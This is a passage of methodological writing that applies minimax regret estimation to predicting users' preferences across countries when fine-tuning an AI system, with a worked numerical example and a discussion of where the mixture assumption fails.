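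A different assumption avoids the need for a numerical bound. In *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026) assume that the treatment effects in a new population are a weighted average of the effects at the sites already studied, with unknown weights. They choose the prediction that minimizes the most its squared error in the new population could exceed that of the best possible prediction. This prediction is also a weighted average of the predictions for each site. Calculating its weights doesn't require individual records from the sites, which would help a developer who can't move users' data between countries.

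For example, suppose the detailed answer's average advantage is −0.1 in one country, 0 in a second and 0.5 in a third, and the developer knows these figures exactly. If we ignore differences between people within each country, the minimax prediction for a new country is 0.2, the midpoint of the two extremes, however many raters each country had. A developer who acts on this prediction always serves the detailed answer and risks a regret of 0.1. But their method minimises prediction error rather than welfare loss. Serving the detailed answer 83% of the time would lower the largest regret against the best single policy to 0.083, by the earlier formula for two options.

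To use this method for fine-tuning, again by inference, a developer would have to assume that users in the new country are a mixture of the users already studied. With Community Alignment's five countries, Japanese users would have to resemble some mixture of American, French, Italian, Brazilian and Indian users, and the same mixture would have to fit both young and old. The assumption fails if Japanese users care about something, such as levels of politeness, that matters little in the other five countries.

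Neither method can correct a mistake that all the raters share. If people in every country approve of flattery that does them no good, all the estimates are biased in the same direction, and so is every weighted average of them.
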